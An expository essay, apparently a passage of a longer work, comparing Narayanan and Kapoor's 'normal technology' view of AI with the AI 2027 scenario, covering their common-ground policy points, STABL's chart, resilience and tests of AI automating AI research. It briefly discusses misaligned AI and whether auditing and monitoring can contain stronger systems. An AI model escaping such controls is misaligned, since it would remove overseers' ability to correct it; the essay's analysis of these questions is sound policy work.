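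In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations then change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in a model doesn't change the economy equally suddenly. They expect the largest effects to take decades. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like that make hospitals cautious. They also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

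The essay appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The scenario's team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users, not the most careful, will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but the team cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without going through their institutions. The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A company that uses AI to improve its own models can ignore most of the barriers that slow hospitals.

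The two teams also disagree about how to handle uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also reject calculations like the one about the two projects above, because there are no similar past events to base a probability on. The AI Futures Project answered with the example of early March 2020, when some people thought a global Covid pandemic was too speculative to prepare for because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. The comparison shows that waiting for solid probabilities can be harmful, but not that the risk from AI is high. The team admits that this risk is harder to forecast than nuclear war.

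### Common ground with *AI 2027*

In July 2025 Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET with the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, one of the writers of *AI 2027*. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed to find any. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published eleven points of agreement on 12 November. On policy, they agreed that:

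- developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, invest in alignment research and not rely on alignment as the only defence
- AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions
- frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe
- independent auditors should examine systems during and after training, with stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers
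- governments should build the expertise to follow and evaluate AI
- using AI throughout the economy is generally good
- governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret, and information about capabilities and incidents should reach the public quickly

This agreement is unusually well documented, because each side had already published its reasons and could see where the other's differed. The remaining disagreements are large:

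| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* writers |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match the best people at almost everything? | Not soon; people will outperform it in many jobs for at least 50 years | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Obstacles outside the laboratory still limit progress | Capabilities rise very rapidly |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Little about whether AI can do the job | For some tests, how close AI is to automating AI research |
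| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Yes | Only while systems are fairly weak |

The last disagreement matters most for policy. If auditing and monitoring can always contain an AI system, governments have no reason to stop anyone from building a stronger one. If those methods will eventually fail, they provide only temporary protection, and someone has to decide how to use that time. The AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies and only 25% opponents", but most proposals for drastic action are in the 25% on which they disagree.

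The joint list also omits discrimination, surveillance and working conditions, which the 2025 essay treated as real, large-scale risks. These dropped out in the search for agreement with people who expect superintelligence, so the common ground is mainly on the safety camp's subjects.

### STABL's chart

On 10 November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor founded a nonprofit laboratory, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani, who had helped lead the work on both the California Report and the EU code. The three had written about open models together in 2023.

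Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) explain their position with a two-by-two chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

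People at the top left think superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. They include many chief executives of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. People at the bottom right treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL places itself at the top right, among people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

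Medicine is the main example. Someone at the top left may expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone at the bottom right may answer only that clinical trials take years. STABL proposes asking which parts of a trial could safely go faster and how regulators would have to change.

The chart's axes don't refer to ethics or safety, but its two criticised corners look rather like unflattering descriptions of the two camps. Many ethics researchers would reject the description of their camp. Someone who opposes a welfare algorithm because it treats claimants unfairly may also think the old welfare office was unfair and want to change both. Deborah Raji's proposals for national incident reporting and an audit oversight board would create new institutions, so they don't fit the bottom-right corner either. The chart describes where STABL wants to work better than it describes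 where everyone else stands.

### The case for resilience

According to STABL, the most neglected defence against AI risks is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case at length earlier in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products.

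In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor compare resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, but it could work because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. Supporters of compute governance disagree, because they regard advanced chips as one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls a modest measure, but point out that downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions delay the spread of capabilities by a few months, governments need to use those months to prepare.

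For cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend extending rewards for reporting security flaws beyond technology companies' products, and using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids. For biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and tracking of dangerous supplies. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. A president can restrict one company with a single order but can't secure thousands of hospitals that way. The measures need money and cooperation from many agencies, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have neglected them.

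Resilience is a less convincing answer to some other dangers. The AI Futures Project objects that better defences do not help if the defender's AI is misaligned. At the other extreme, a stronger power grid does nothing for someone unfairly rejected by hiring software. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience in more diffuse risks.

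Resilience now has advocates elsewhere, though it may still be short of money. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) argued that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in December, in *Load-Bearing*, that American critical infrastructure was adopting AI faster than anyone could protect it.

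### Measuring AI research by AI

STABL also plans to test whether AI can automate AI research. Most existing tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI has improved quickly at those. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. Through a project called CRUX, they will regularly give AI agents long, messy research problems as models improve. In the first round, experts clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

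Scale AI's *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reported in December on how AI agents did on 45 research tasks, each with a working baseline and a best possible score. Agents were scored on how much of the gap between the two they closed. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and an agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the remaining 89 points, or 71%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the main stage of building a model. Yi and Gosai concluded that self-improving AI had not arrived. But the best possible score can be perfect accuracy or zero error, which human researchers may not reach either, so 29.7% doesn't show how far the models are behind people.

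A numerical score can't capture whether an agent chose a question worth asking, and reviewers may apply different standards from one round to the next. Neither method shows what happens inside a company with unreleased models, where METR had just found signs that AI might have crossed an early-warning threshold.

It's also unclear how much any result should change people's minds. In a note to the common-ground essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. But their guide says that the thesis would still hold in that case, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology, and that a new breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of the thesis. A better test of their view would be how quickly AI changes hospitals, courts and factories once AI research is automated.

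### Where others place them

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the AI Now Institute's annual report, lists Narayanan among about 50 people who gave contributions and feedback. The list also includes Timnit Gebru, Chen and Andrew Strait, who had moved from the Ada Lovelace Institute to Britain's AI Security Institute. It shows that Narayanan is on working terms with the ethics camp, but not that he agrees with the report. Brennan and colleagues call for rejecting the industry's current path and write that it is time to build, "just not AI". Five months later, Narayanan endorsed the claim that spreading AI through the economy is generally good.

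People outside the camps disagree about whether Narayanan and Kapoor are at one end of the debate or in the middle. *Understanding AI as a social technology* notes that the journalist Ezra Klein paired their essay with *AI 2027* to represent two different views. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) places their essay between those who dismiss AI as hype and those who expect superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that only people in Silicon Valley would call them sceptics.

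Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, has criticised a different kind of middle position, held by people who acknowledge the harms of AI products but defend using them carefully. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call this position "untenable", partly because taking it means making excuses for AI companies. They suggest distinguishing between the technologies sold as "AI", so that a journalist can use software that reads scanned text without having to defend chatbots.

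Their argument is about whether to use these products, and it is compatible with research on how to regulate them. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot could still support independent audits and whistleblower protection. But the argument conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that wider use is generally good. A researcher could therefore agree with both pairs about audits and still have to choose between them on whether a hospital should buy such a product.
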